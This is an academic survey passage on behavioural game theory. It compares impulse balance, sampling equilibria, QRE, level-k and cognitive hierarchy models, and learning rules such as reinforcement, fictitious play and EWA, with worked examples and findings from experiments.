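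- In action-sampling equilibrium, players best respond to a small random sample of the other side's past actions.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, players recall an equal number of their own past payoffs from each action and choose the action with the higher total.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, players who could have earned more with the other action feel an impulse towards it, in proportion to the amount they missed. Frequencies settle where the expected impulses in the two directions are equal. Losses count double, a loss being any payoff below what the player could have guaranteed with a single action.

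Impulse balance has no parameter to estimate, so it makes a definite prediction for the game with X = 9, where nobody can lose in this sense. Row misses 1 when playing Heads against Tails, which happens with probability p(1 − q), and misses 9 when playing Tails against Heads, which happens with probability (1 − p)q. Balance requires p(1 − q) = 9(1 − p)q. Column misses 1 whenever the choices match, so balance requires pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), or p + q = 1. Together, the two conditions give p = 0.75 and q = 0.25. The shares in the experiment by McKelvey and colleagues, 0.64 and 0.24, are closer to these values than to any logit QRE without risk aversion.

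In the Bonn data, Nash equilibrium predicted play least accurately when the equilibrium mixtures were lopsided. In the most extreme constant-sum game, the two players' equilibrium shares are 9 and 91 per cent, and the students averaged 8 and 69. In a game with equilibrium shares of 45 and 64 per cent, they averaged 45 and 60. When the equilibrium is close to an even split, every reasonable theory predicts something similar, so a good fit is weak evidence for any of them. Play was nearer to Nash equilibrium in the second hundred rounds than in the first, but in both halves Nash equilibrium fitted worst of the theories compared.

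Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium. They held λ fixed across all twelve games at their estimate of 8.84, which was far too high. At that value QRE is almost the same as Nash equilibrium, and it predicts shares of 7 and 88 per cent in the most extreme game. At λ = 1 QRE predicts 4 and 63 per cent, which is closer overall to the students' 8 and 69.

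Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, corrected this and other errors. Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worse than the other four theories, which did about equally well. Brunner and his co-authors also suspected that impulse balance owed some of its success to the double weight on losses. When they added the same aversion to losses to the other non-Nash theories and applied them to data from earlier experiments, those theories outperformed impulse balance.

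Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games: Reply*, accepted the corrections but thought that "about equally well" was an overstatement. In their new tests, both sampling theories outperformed QRE across all twelve games, impulse balance outperformed it in the non-constant-sum games, and QRE outperformed none of the three. They also found that the argument about losses did not hold for the Bonn games, where adding loss aversion made the two sampling theories and Nash equilibrium fit worse.

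Both sides of the dispute rank Nash equilibrium last, so the result about it stands. We learn less from the dispute about how players make their choices. Each game yields only two average shares, and theories based on noisy maximizing, small samples and regret can all predict nearly the same two numbers. Telling the theories apart probably requires data on the order of individual choices.

### Can QRE be wrong?

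Selten and colleagues also objected that the best-fitting λ ranged from 0 to 3.62 across the data sets in the exchange. A theory whose parameter varies that much between experiments can be fitted to each one afterwards without predicting any of them in advance. The same problem applies to action sampling, whose best-fitting sample size ranged from 1 to 12 observations.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, had already proved a stronger result. In any game, any choice frequencies in which every action occurs are a QRE for some set of disturbances, provided each action's disturbance can have its own distribution with mean zero. The same holds if the disturbances all have the same distribution but can be correlated.

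For example, suppose one action pays 1, another pays 2, and a player picks the worse one 90 per cent of the time. Let the better action have no disturbance, and let the worse action's disturbance be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The worse action then appears to pay 3 nine times out of ten, and the player chooses it each of those times. A different disturbance could produce any other percentage just as easily.

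A close fit in one game is therefore uninformative unless the researcher has restricted the disturbances beforehand. Haile and colleagues argued that QRE's predictions come from these extra restrictions, so a test of QRE is always partly a test of the restrictions. They did not regard this as a criticism of the idea of QRE.

In a 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues answer that nearly all applications do restrict the disturbances, by assuming that they are independent and identically distributed across actions. Their more general answer is regular QRE, which they proposed in 2005. It drops the disturbances and puts four conditions on the response function directly:

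1. Every action has a positive probability.
2. The probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs.
3. An action's probability rises when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
4. Actions with higher expected payoffs have higher probabilities.

The last condition alone restricts play when X = 9. If Row plays Heads less than half the time, Heads is Column's better action, so Column must play it more than half the time. But Heads is Row's better action whenever Column plays it more than 10 per cent of the time, so Row must play it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, Column cannot play Heads less than 10 or more than 50 per cent of the time. Regular QRE therefore excludes four fifths of the possible combinations, and an experiment could easily have contradicted it. The shares in the experiment by McKelvey and colleagues are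 inside the permitted region, although no single response curve for both players can produce them.

The conditions exclude more in some games than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, they allow any rate of cooperation below one half, which Goeree and colleagues concede is a weak prediction.

Holding the noise parameter λ fixed across games is a harder test of QRE. Goeree and colleagues apply λ = 0.4 to two experiments by Russell Cooper and co-authors. In a prisoner's dilemma with random rematching, QRE predicts about 22 per cent cooperation, and subjects cooperated 20 to 25 per cent of the time in the later rounds. The other game was a battle of the sexes, in which two players earn nothing if they choose the same action, and 6 and 2 if they choose different ones. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the less profitable action 25 per cent of the time. QRE predicts about 40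 per cent, and the observed share was 37. The agreement is encouraging, but Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect a λ from one experiment to fit another with different subjects and payment rules.

Haile and colleagues worked out tests that need no logit formula. One test assumes that the disturbances stay the same when payoffs change. Researchers calculate each action's expected payoff relative to the player's average over all actions, then rank the actions by how much that figure improved between two games. The share of choices going to the top-ranked action must not fall from the first game to the second, nor must the combined share of the top two, and so on down the list. A milder assumption is that a player's disturbances stay the same when only the opponent's payoffs change. In a two-action game, the player must then choose an action more often whenever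 the opponent's new behaviour makes it relatively more profitable. Researchers can check this by calculating the expected payoffs from the opponent's observed choices.

QRE with fixed noise has a mixed record. Haile and colleagues cite one success, in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two people name prices and the lower one earns a bonus. They also report that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally rejected it in auction experiments, and that Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed λ predicted poorly across different games. Several studies suggest that the noise depends on the scale of the payoffs. Others find that the best-fitting noise changes as players gain experience, which matters most for convergence. QRE can describe how far play is from Nash equilibrium at a given stage of a session, but it does not model how λ changes, so it cannot predict whether further rounds would close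 the gap.

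## First-round choices, level-k reasoning and the effect of repetition

QRE assumes that players correctly anticipate one another's choices, which is hard to believe in the first round, when nobody has seen anyone play. Level-k models drop this assumption and have players respond sensibly to beliefs that may be wrong. In the game that did most to establish these models, almost nobody plays the single equilibrium at first, but groups approach it within a few rounds.

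### The guessing game

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Economists also call this game the beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that other readers found prettiest.

In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses 0. If the highest number chosen is above 0, two thirds of the average must be below it, so whoever chose it could improve their chances by going lower. Players can also get to 0 by elimination. The average cannot exceed 100, so guesses above 67 make no sense. If everyone sees this, guesses above 44 make no sense either, then guesses above 30, and so on. Reaching 0 takes infinitely many steps, and each step requires confidence that the others have taken the one before. Crawford reports that when subjects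 first encounter a game, across many kinds of games, they seldom choose a dominated action but usually respect at most three or four rounds of this elimination.

The game avoids several problems of the matching-pennies experiments. Nobody has to randomise, and repetition adds no new equilibrium outcomes.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds, with a prize of 20 marks (about $13) per round. The 67 subjects in the two-thirds version guessed 36.7 on average in the first round. None chose 0, and only 6 per cent chose numbers below 10. The best guess was about 25, so they were right to avoid 0. When the target was half the average instead, the mean guess fell to 27, so subjects were paying attention to the rule.

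### Levels and the cognitive hierarchy

A level-k model starts with a level-0 player, who follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Nagel put level 0 at 50, which is both the average of random guesses and an obvious number to pick. A level-k player then guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, or 33.3 at level 1 and 22.2 at level 2. Almost half of the first guesses were close to one of these two numbers (from 30 to 37, or from 20 to 25), and few fell between those ranges. No more than a tenth were at level 3 or above.

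A level-3 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 2, which is an odd thing for a sophisticated person to believe. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, players instead expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

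where τ (tau) is the average level. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower groups but ignores the possibility that anyone thinks as hard as they do. So the player believes that the share of others at a lower level h is f(h) divided by f(0) + … + f(k − 1).

If τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player, so a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to guess 50 and 60 per cent to guess 33.3. The expected average is therefore 40, and the level-2 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7.

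| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, level-k | 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| Guess, cognitive hierarchy | 50 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 23.9 |
| Share of players, cognitive hierarchy | 22% | 33% | 25% | 13% |

Level-k guesses approach 0 as the level rises, so a high-level player among ordinary people would lose. Cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22 because players' beliefs about others become more accurate at higher levels. The cognitive hierarchy model's average guess is between 33 and 34, close to Nagel's 36.7. Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, Camerer and colleagues found a median τ of 1.61, and they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for other games.

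The level-k model does worse with two players. The lower of two guesses is always closer to two thirds of their average, so a player who chooses 0 cannot lose, and every player above level 0 should choose it. People choose 0 more often in pairs than in threes, but not nearly as often as the model predicts. Some subjects evidently misunderstand the game itself, which wrong beliefs about other people can't explain.

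Breitmoser makes a more technical objection in *Hierarchical Reasoning versus Iterated Reasoning in p-Beauty Contest Guessing Games*. The prize goes to the closest guess, even if it is not accurate. In a group of 16, a player who is sure that everyone else will guess 50 wins with any guess from 14 to 49, so 33.3 is only one of many best responses. Modelling the best responses exactly makes the fit considerably worse. Defenders of level-k can reply that subjects probably aim at the target and don't work out which other numbers would also win. That is plausible, but level-k then describes a rule of thumb more than it describes people optimising against mistaken beliefs.

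Level-k reasoning also offers a simple explanation for the one-shot matching-pennies games, in which nearly all Row players chose Heads, which offered the large prize. A level-1 Row player expects Column to choose at random and so plays Heads. A level-2 Column player expects this and plays Tails.

### How many people follow a level

A player in Nagel's game might guess 22 for at least two reasons. The player may be using level-2 reasoning, or may rule out everything above 67, treat the remaining numbers as equally likely, and so expect an average of 33.3 and guess 22.2.

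In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) designed 16 games to distinguish between such explanations. Each player has a range of permitted guesses and a target, and earns more the closer their guess is to their target times their partner's guess. For example, player A might have a range of 100 to 500 and a target of 0.7, and player B a range of 300 to 900 and a target of 1.5.

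- At level 1, A expects B to guess 600 on average, and guesses 420.
- At level 2, A expects B to guess 1.5 × 300 = 450, and guesses 315.
- An A who merely rules out B's guesses above 750 (1.5 times A's maximum) expects 525 on average, and guesses 367.5.
- In equilibrium, A guesses 500.

Subjects met a new partner in each game and received no feedback. Of 88 subjects, 43 matched one type's guess to within half a unit in at least 7 of the 16 games. Twenty of them were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight played the equilibrium. With hundreds of possible guesses in each game, so many matches can hardly be luck. The matches also show that the 35 subjects at levels 1 to 3 could do the arithmetic and wanted the money, so it was their beliefs about their partners that kept them from equilibrium.

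The ranges and targets stayed hidden until a subject clicked on them, so the computer recorded what each person looked up and in what order. Using these records, Costa-Gomes and Crawford could classify 55 subjects, including 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2 and 10 as equilibrium players. No type reliably described the other 33, more than a third of the subjects. Most subjects without a clear match still avoided dominated guesses much more often than they would have by chance.

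### Neural networks as a benchmark

The designers of these experiments chose games to suit the question. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) instead had a computer generate 2,416 games with two actions per player. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people online, each of whom played 20 games without feedback. They then trained a neural network on the choices to estimate how much of the behaviour could be predicted from the payoffs. On a scale from 0 per cent for random guessing to 100 per cent for the network, Nash equilibrium scored 24 per cent, and a model that combined level-1 reasoning, logit choice and risk aversion scored 82 per cent.

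Nash equilibrium's low score is probably partly due to the scoring method. Every game had at least one equilibrium in pure strategies, and a prediction that everybody will choose the same action loses points for each person who chooses another. The gap between 82 and 100 is more informative because it consists of regularities that the standard behavioural models don't capture.

Zhu and colleagues let small neural networks set the behavioural model's parameters separately for each game. The score rose to 97 per cent when the level, the noise in players' choices and their beliefs about other people's noise could all vary. It was 96 per cent when everyone was fixed at level 2 and only the two noise parameters could vary, so letting the depth of reasoning vary between games added almost nothing. Games differed instead in how reliably people found the best response. People were less reliable when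 each action had advantages over the other that were hard to weigh up, or when equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games that were more complex according to the model's measure and were less sure of their choices, although the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

One complaint about QRE is that its λ differs from one data set to the next. Some of that variation seems to be predictable from the payoff table, since the models predicted choices in games they had not been fitted to. But the resulting theory contains a neural network, so it is harder to interpret and could fit many other patterns.

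A flexible network can also introduce strategic reasoning where a theorist does not expect it. GameNet, an earlier model, used one network to describe level-0 players and added higher levels on top. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) proved that GameNet's level-0 network could compute a response to the opponent's likely choice. Their replacement first reduces the two payoffs in each cell of the table to one number, such as their sum or difference. This removes information the network would need to both work out the opponent's preferences and respond to them.

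The restricted network alone predicted 26,553 choices from 366 games less accurately than a two-parameter model with random level-0 players. After d'Eon and colleagues added one level of strategic reasoning, the network did about as well as GameNet. This is good evidence that people reason about their opponents in the first round. Adding a second or third level made the predictions worse, possibly because the larger models overfitted the data, so the experiment does not show that people stop at one level.

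### Whether levels rise with experience

Guesses in the two-thirds game fall quickly with repetition. Averaged over Nagel's four sessions, the mean went from 36.7 in the first round to 23.9, 15.9 and 9.2, a drop of at least a third each time. *Iterated Dominance and Iterated Best-Response in Experimental P-Beauty Contests* (Ho, Weigelt and Camerer, 1998) also found reliable convergence to equilibrium. In its experiments, the multiple of the average, the size of the group and experience with a similar game affected how subjects chose and learned. In Nagel's data, the median fell faster when the target was half the average than when it was two thirds.

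Guesses can fall from round to round without players reasoning more deeply. Suppose the average in one round is 22.2 and a player then guesses 9.9. That is a level-4 guess if the player started from 50, but only a level-2 guess if the player started from the average that everyone has just seen. A player who stays at level 2 and always starts from the latest average will therefore approach 0.

Nagel measured levels from the previous round's average. In the two-thirds sessions, guesses divided as follows.

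| Level, from the previous average | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, or above the previous average | 28% | 18% | 9% |
| 1 | 21% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| 3 or higher | 19% | 19% | 33% |

Nagel concluded that depth of reasoning does not increase, because level 2 remained the most common, but this seems slightly too strong. The share at level 1 or below fell from about half to a fifth, and the share at level 3 or higher grew in the last round, so the average level rose slightly. The classification also became less reliable as guesses shrank. By the fourth round level 2 covered a range only about three units wide, and after the first round guesses no longer clustered around the predicted points. However, if everyone stayed at level 2, guesses would still fall by more than half each round, so the moving starting point can account for most of the fall.

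The sessions with a multiple of 4/3 support this reading, because convergence was easier when players could reach equilibrium by responding to what they had just seen. Everyone choosing 100 is an equilibrium in those sessions, and from the second round 100 was also the best response to how people were playing. By the fourth round, 68 per cent of subjects chose it. In the two-thirds sessions, where the best response kept moving, only one player had gone below 1 by then.

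Nagel preferred an explanation without levels, in which players who had aimed too high relative to the last average aim lower next time, and those who had aimed too low aim higher. About 73 per cent of adjustments went in the predicted direction. Ho and colleagues found that this explanation fitted their data less well than one in which players best respond to earlier choices, or to those best responses. Learning models such as experience-weighted attraction (EWA) are another alternative without levels.

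The model in Gill and Prowse's *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (2016) allows for both kinds of change. Level-0 players copy the group's last average, and some players move up one level during the session. The 780 students in the experiment first took a test of abstract reasoning and then played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with a target of 70 per cent of the average. Students with higher test scores played at higher levels and earned more, but even groups of high scorers were usually not quite at equilibrium by the end. In the last two rounds, all three members chose 0 in 29 per cent of cases in these groups, 15 per cent in mixed groups and 13 per cent in groups of low scorers.

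Students knew whether their opponents had scored in the top or bottom half. High scorers played at higher levels against other high scorers, while low scorers did not adjust to their opponents. At least for high scorers, then, the level they played at partly reflected their judgement of the opponent, not just a limit on how far they could think. Ability mattered too, since Gill and Prowse estimate that subjects generally played below the level that would have earned them the most.

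If a player's level reflects a judgement about others, it should change as the player watches them. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (Ho and Su, 2013) applies this idea to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. By backward induction from the last turn, the first player should take at once, but people usually pass. In the model, players begin with different guesses about each other's levels, revise them after each game and adjust their own level to match. The model reproduces the early passing and its decline with repetition, but it always ends in the backward-induction solution, so it cannot describe a group that settles somewhere else. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* combines the two kinds of learning. Its level-0 players follow past play, while its higher-level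 players revise their beliefs and change level.

Some language models show neither kind of adjustment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested the Qwen 2.5 family, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round game in which four players decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token contributed pays every player 0.4, so a selfish player keeps everything. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Teo takes this to mean that the models retrieve a level of reasoning for each type of game and do not revise it. The evidence is indirect, because the models played the guessing game only once, and people may contribute less because their partners disappoint them rather than because they reason more deeply. Qwen 2.5 is also much weaker than the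 strongest models of 2026, and Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round.

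## Fitting models of learning to round-by-round choices

In the guessing game, players approach equilibrium mainly by responding to the last average. A learning model generalises this to a rule that turns everything a player has seen so far into probabilities for the next choice, so researchers can check it against the order of the choices as well as their totals. Unlike QRE, it also predicts how play will change if the session continues.

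### Reinforcement and belief

Reinforcement learning, in the psychologists' sense, means repeating actions that have paid well. The player has an attraction to each action, a number that rises when the action pays. If φ (phi) is the share of an old attraction that survives from one round to the next, the attraction to action j after round t is

A(j, t) = φA(j, t − 1) + the payoff received, if the player chose j,

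A(j, t) = φA(j, t − 1), if the player chose something else.

A player who learns like this needs no belief about the opponent and need not even know that there is one.

Fictitious play works through beliefs. Let b(t) be the player's belief, after round t, that the opponent will play Heads, and let n(t) be the amount of experience behind it. Then

n(t) = φn(t − 1) + 1,

b(t) = [φn(t − 1)b(t − 1) + h(t)] / n(t),

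where h(t) is 1 if the opponent has just played Heads and 0 otherwise. With φ = 1 every past round counts equally, and with φ = 0 only the last one counts. The player then best responds to the belief, or in the stochastic version uses logit choice.

Fictitious play, like reinforcement, can be described without beliefs. An action's expected payoff, given the opponent's past frequencies, is the average of what that action would have earned in each past round. A player could therefore keep a running average of those payoffs for every action, including the ones not chosen, and behave exactly like someone who tracks the opponent. The main difference from reinforcement is then that a fictitious player also learns from what the unchosen actions would have earned.

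### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho (1999) built a model on this connection in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*. Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) has two update equations:

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1,

A(j, t) = [φN(t − 1)A(j, t − 1) + w(j, t)π(j, t)] / N(t).

Here π(j, t) is the payoff that action j earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's actual choice in round t. The weight w(j, t) is 1 for the chosen action and δ (delta) for the others, so δ measures how much forgone payoffs count. N(t) is the experience weight, which grows at a rate set by ρ (rho), and φ again controls how fast old attractions decay. A logit rule with parameter λ converts the attractions into choice probabilities for the next round. The starting values N(0) and A(j, 0) represent any experience and inclinations players have before the first round.

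*Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data* (Ichimura and Bracht, 2001) gives the conditions under which EWA reduces to each of the older rules. The models in the last two rows of the table are special cases of the model in the second row.

| Rule | δ | φ and ρ | Starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 0 | ρ = 0 | N(0) = 1 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 1 | φ = ρ | Attractions equal expected payoffs under the initial belief |
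| Fictitious play | 1 | φ = ρ = 1 | As above |
| Response to the last round only | 1 | φ = ρ = 0 | Irrelevant after one round |

The parameter ρ affects whether attractions accumulate payoffs or average them. Suppose an action pays 1 every round, the player always chooses it, and φ = 0.9. If ρ = 0, payoffs accumulate and the attraction climbs towards 10. If ρ = 0.9, the attraction is an average and approaches 1. Logit choice depends on differences between attractions, so when payoffs accumulate, choices can become sharper over the session even with λ constant.

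### Two rounds by hand

In the matching-pennies game with X = 9, the Row player earns 9 if both play Heads, 1 if both play Tails and nothing otherwise. Suppose Row initially believes that Column plays Heads 10 per cent of the time. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 0.9, so both attractions start at 0.9 and Row is equally likely to play Heads or Tails in the first round. Let N(0) = 1 and λ = 0.5. The EWA player has δ = 0.5, φ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The other two players have φ = 1 and the values of δ and ρ from the table above.

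In round 1, Row plays Tails and Column plays Heads. Row earns 0 but would have earned 9 by playing Heads. For the EWA player, N(1) = 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5. The attraction to Heads becomes (0.9 + 0.5 × 9)/1.5 = 3.6, and the attraction to Tails becomes (0.9 + 0)/1.5 = 0.6. The difference is 3, so the chance of Heads in round 2 is 1/[1 + exp(−0.5 × 3)], or 82 per cent.

In round 2, suppose Row plays Tails again and Column also plays Tails. Row earns 1 and would have earned 0 with Heads. N(2) = 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 1.75. The attraction to Heads is (1.5 × 3.6 + 0)/1.75 = 3.09, and the attraction to Tails is (1.5 × 0.6 + 1)/1.75 = 1.09.

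| | Reinforcement | EWA | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractions to Heads and Tails after round 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 3.6 and 0.6 | 4.95 and 0.45 |
| Chance of Heads in round 2 | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Attractions to Heads and Tails after round 2 | 0.9 and 1.9 | 3.09 and 1.09 | 3.3 and 0.63 |
| Chance of Heads in round 3 | 38% | 73% | 79% |

After the same two rounds, the reinforcement learner leans towards Tails, which has paid 1, while the fictitious-play learner leans strongly towards Heads, which would have paid 9. The reinforcement learner learned nothing from the first round because the prize was on the side it didn't choose.

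Reinforcement is also affected by adding the same amount to every payoff, which should not matter. If the experimenter paid Row an extra 1 in every cell of the table, Tails would have earned 1 in the first round, and the reinforcement learner would have become more likely to play Tails even though it was the wrong choice. The fictitious player would behave as before. In EWA the problem remains whenever δ is below 1, so an estimate of δ depends on what the researcher assumes people regard as a payoff of zero.

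The rules also lead to different long-run outcomes. If stochastic fictitious play converges with φ = 1, beliefs come to match the actual choice frequencies, so the players reach a logit QRE. While λ stays fixed, further rounds will not bring them closer to the Nash equilibrium.

### Predicting experiments not used in the fitting

In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) collected every experiment they could find in which subjects played at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added one of their own. To predict each experiment, they estimated a model's parameters from the other experiments and simulated the whole session. Even a reinforcement rule with a single parameter predicted better than equilibrium. Predictions improved when the simulated players could forget and experiment, or when they formed beliefs as in stochastic fictitious play.

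Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to part of each of three data sets and predicted the rest. They estimated δ at around 0.5, which means that forgone payoffs counted about half as much as received ones. Their estimates of φ were between 0.8 and 1, and those of ρ ranged from 0 to φ. They generally rejected both reinforcement and belief learning in favour of EWA, though belief models did better in some constant-sum games. In a 1997 working-paper version, reinforcement often fitted the data used for estimation better than belief learning did but predicted the rest less accurately, which is a reason to distrust comparisons based on fit alone.

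The two projects gave their models different tasks. Camerer and Ho estimated EWA by maximum likelihood, which scores how well a model forecasts each choice from the actual history of play up to that point. In a simulated session, the model has to generate its own history. A model can forecast individual choices well by capturing habits that tell us little about the long run, so a ranking on one task need not hold on the other.

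The choice of games was also a problem. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) point out in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* that equilibrium had predicted much worse in some experimenters' games than in others'. They therefore had a computer draw 40 two-action constant-sum games at random, keeping only games with a unique mixed equilibrium. Fixed pairs played one game each for 500 rounds, with a chance to win 4 cents per round. The researchers estimated the parameters from the first 30 games, each played by one pair, and tested the predictions on the other ten, each played by nine pairs from Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh.

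Erev and colleagues expressed a model's accuracy as an equivalent number of observations. This is the number of other pairs one would have to watch play a game before their average predicted a new pair's choice frequencies as well as the model does.

| Model | Squared error, 30 fitted games | Squared error, 10 new games | Equivalent pairs, all 500 rounds | First 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
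| Reinforcement | 0.0223 | 0.0274 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 0.0239 | 0.0287 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| EWA | 0.0211 | 0.0284 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.0389 | 0.0572 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

EWA fitted the first 30 games best, as expected of the model with the most parameters, but predicted the new games slightly less well than reinforcement did. The differences between the learning models are small. In the new games, each typically missed by about 17 percentage points, compared with 24 for equilibrium. Pairs playing the same game differed so much that even a perfect forecast of the average would have missed by about 16, so the learning models could have improved very little. With errors this close to the minimum, a tiny change in a model's error would also change the larger equivalent numbers a lot.

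Equilibrium predictions became more accurate as players gained experience. Data from one pair of players predicted play better than equilibrium did in the first 100 rounds, but worse in the last 100. Even after 400 rounds, several times the length of most experiments, data from two pairs still gave better predictions than equilibrium.

EWA's critics complained that it had too many parameters. Ho, Camerer and Chong responded in *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* with a version that has only one. They fixed some parameters at plausible values and replaced others with functions of the player's own experience, which change during the session. This makes psychological sense because players have good reason to discount old rounds when an opponent suddenly changes tactics, but not when the opponent is steady. A fixed φ discounts old rounds at the same rate in both cases.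 An earlier account of the model by the same researchers, *The Economics of Learning Models*, reports tests on seven games. Self-tuning EWA predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original did, and reliably better than an equilibrium model with noise. They also measured how much more subjects would have earned by following a theory's recommendations. This measure is useful because describing people's mistakes accurately would not raise their earnings unless the theory also found a good response to other players.

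### Can the data tell the rules apart?

Experimenters can't observe the rule a subject is using, so they can't directly check whether a statistical method has found the right one. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, got around this by simulating players whose rules he knew. He then applied four methods that researchers had proposed for identifying learning rules, and all four had difficulty identifying the rule that had produced the data.

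Part of the reason is that forgone payoffs enter EWA's choice probabilities multiplied by both λ and δ, so a player who responds weakly to payoffs but gives forgone ones full weight can look much like a player who responds strongly and gives them little weight. Ichimura and Bracht found that the likelihood, which measures how well each set of parameter values accounts for the data, was nearly flat along a ridge where λ times δ is constant. The parameters are hardest to estimate near equilibrium, so the evidence about learning comes from subjects who are still some way from it. In ordinary matching pennies, for example, λ = 0 gives exactly the equilibrium mixture, and the other parameters then have no effect on behaviour, so no data could reveal them.

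The 40 random games show that very different EWA parameters can predict choices almost equally well. The best-fitting player had δ = 0.3 and φ = 0.2, which describes someone who mostly ignores forgone payoffs and forgets almost everything within a few rounds. When Erev and colleagues fixed φ at 1, so that nothing faded, the best δ became 0.9, which describes someone who weighs forgone payoffs almost as heavily as received ones. The error rose only from 0.0211 to 0.0233 in the fitted games and from 0.0284 to 0.0301 in the new games.

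Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, identified a different problem, which affects studies that estimate one set of parameters for everybody. If people differ, pooling them can severely bias the comparison towards reinforcement and against belief learning. Suppose half of the subjects always play Heads with probability 0.8, the other half always play it with probability 0.2, and nobody learns anything. In the pooled data, subjects who have just played Heads play it again 68 per cent of the time, while those who have just played Tails play Heads only 32 per cent of the time. A subject's last choice predicts the next one because it is evidence of which group the subject belongs to. A model that assumes everyone is the same will tend to attribute this pattern to reinforcement, which ties players' future choices to their own past ones.

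The bias affects both goodness of fit and the estimated balance between the two kinds of learning in hybrid models such as EWA. A pooled estimate of δ = 0.5 may therefore understate how much people attend to forgone payoffs. Wilcox also found that letting parameters vary randomly between people greatly reduces the bias, even when the estimator assumes the wrong form of variation.

Researchers have responded to Salmon in several ways. Ichimura and Bracht recommend maximum likelihood, which performed well in their simulations at ordinary sample sizes as long as there were enough subjects. Extra rounds are a poor substitute for more subjects, because the influence of a player's starting attractions fades and later choices provide little information about them. Another option is to collect different data, for instance by asking subjects for their beliefs instead of inferring them from past play.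 *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games* describes an experiment that Salmon designed to be more informative. Its results supported the idea that subjects change their decision rule over time, in which case no single rule would explain a subject's choices throughout a session.

Erev and colleagues treat all the models as false but useful, and if several rules forecast choice frequencies about equally well, a forecaster can use any of them. That seems right for new games of the same kind, but less so when conditions change, since they also note that the models' predictions diverge much more when players receive limited feedback or face rare outcomes.

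### What larger data sets reveal

If a few dozen subjects are too few to distinguish the standard learning rules, they are also too few to reveal what all of those rules miss. *Using Big Data and Machine Learning to Uncover How Players Choose Mixed Strategies* (Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita 2022, revised 2025) draws on a much larger sample. Students on an online course, who had not yet studied mixed equilibrium, each found a partner and played 30 rounds of O'Neill's game with a deck of cards, using a King as the Joker. Usable records came from 2,589 pairs, or 77,670 choices in each role. Nobody supervised or paid the players, so the experiment was less controlled than usual, but the totals resemble O'Neill's. Row players chose the King 35 per cent of the time and won 41.9 per cent of rounds.

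Hirasawa and colleagues fitted each model to four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every pair had been tested. The best model was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next and had more than 5,000 parameters. They scored the other models by the share they achieved of the network's improvement over a baseline that predicts the same mixture every round. EWA achieved 27.6 per cent for Row and 19.5 per cent for Column. In the 2022 version of the study, EWA's share was 30.9 per cent. A model that included only the player's tendency to repeat or avoid their own last four cards did slightly better than EWA in both roles, although it includes no learning about payoffs.

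These are shares of what the network could predict, which was not much. For Row, it gave the card actually played a geometric average probability of about 26.4 per cent, calculated from the likelihoods, compared with 25.7 for the baseline and 25 for random guessing. Most of what people do in this game is unpredictable, at least from the history of play.

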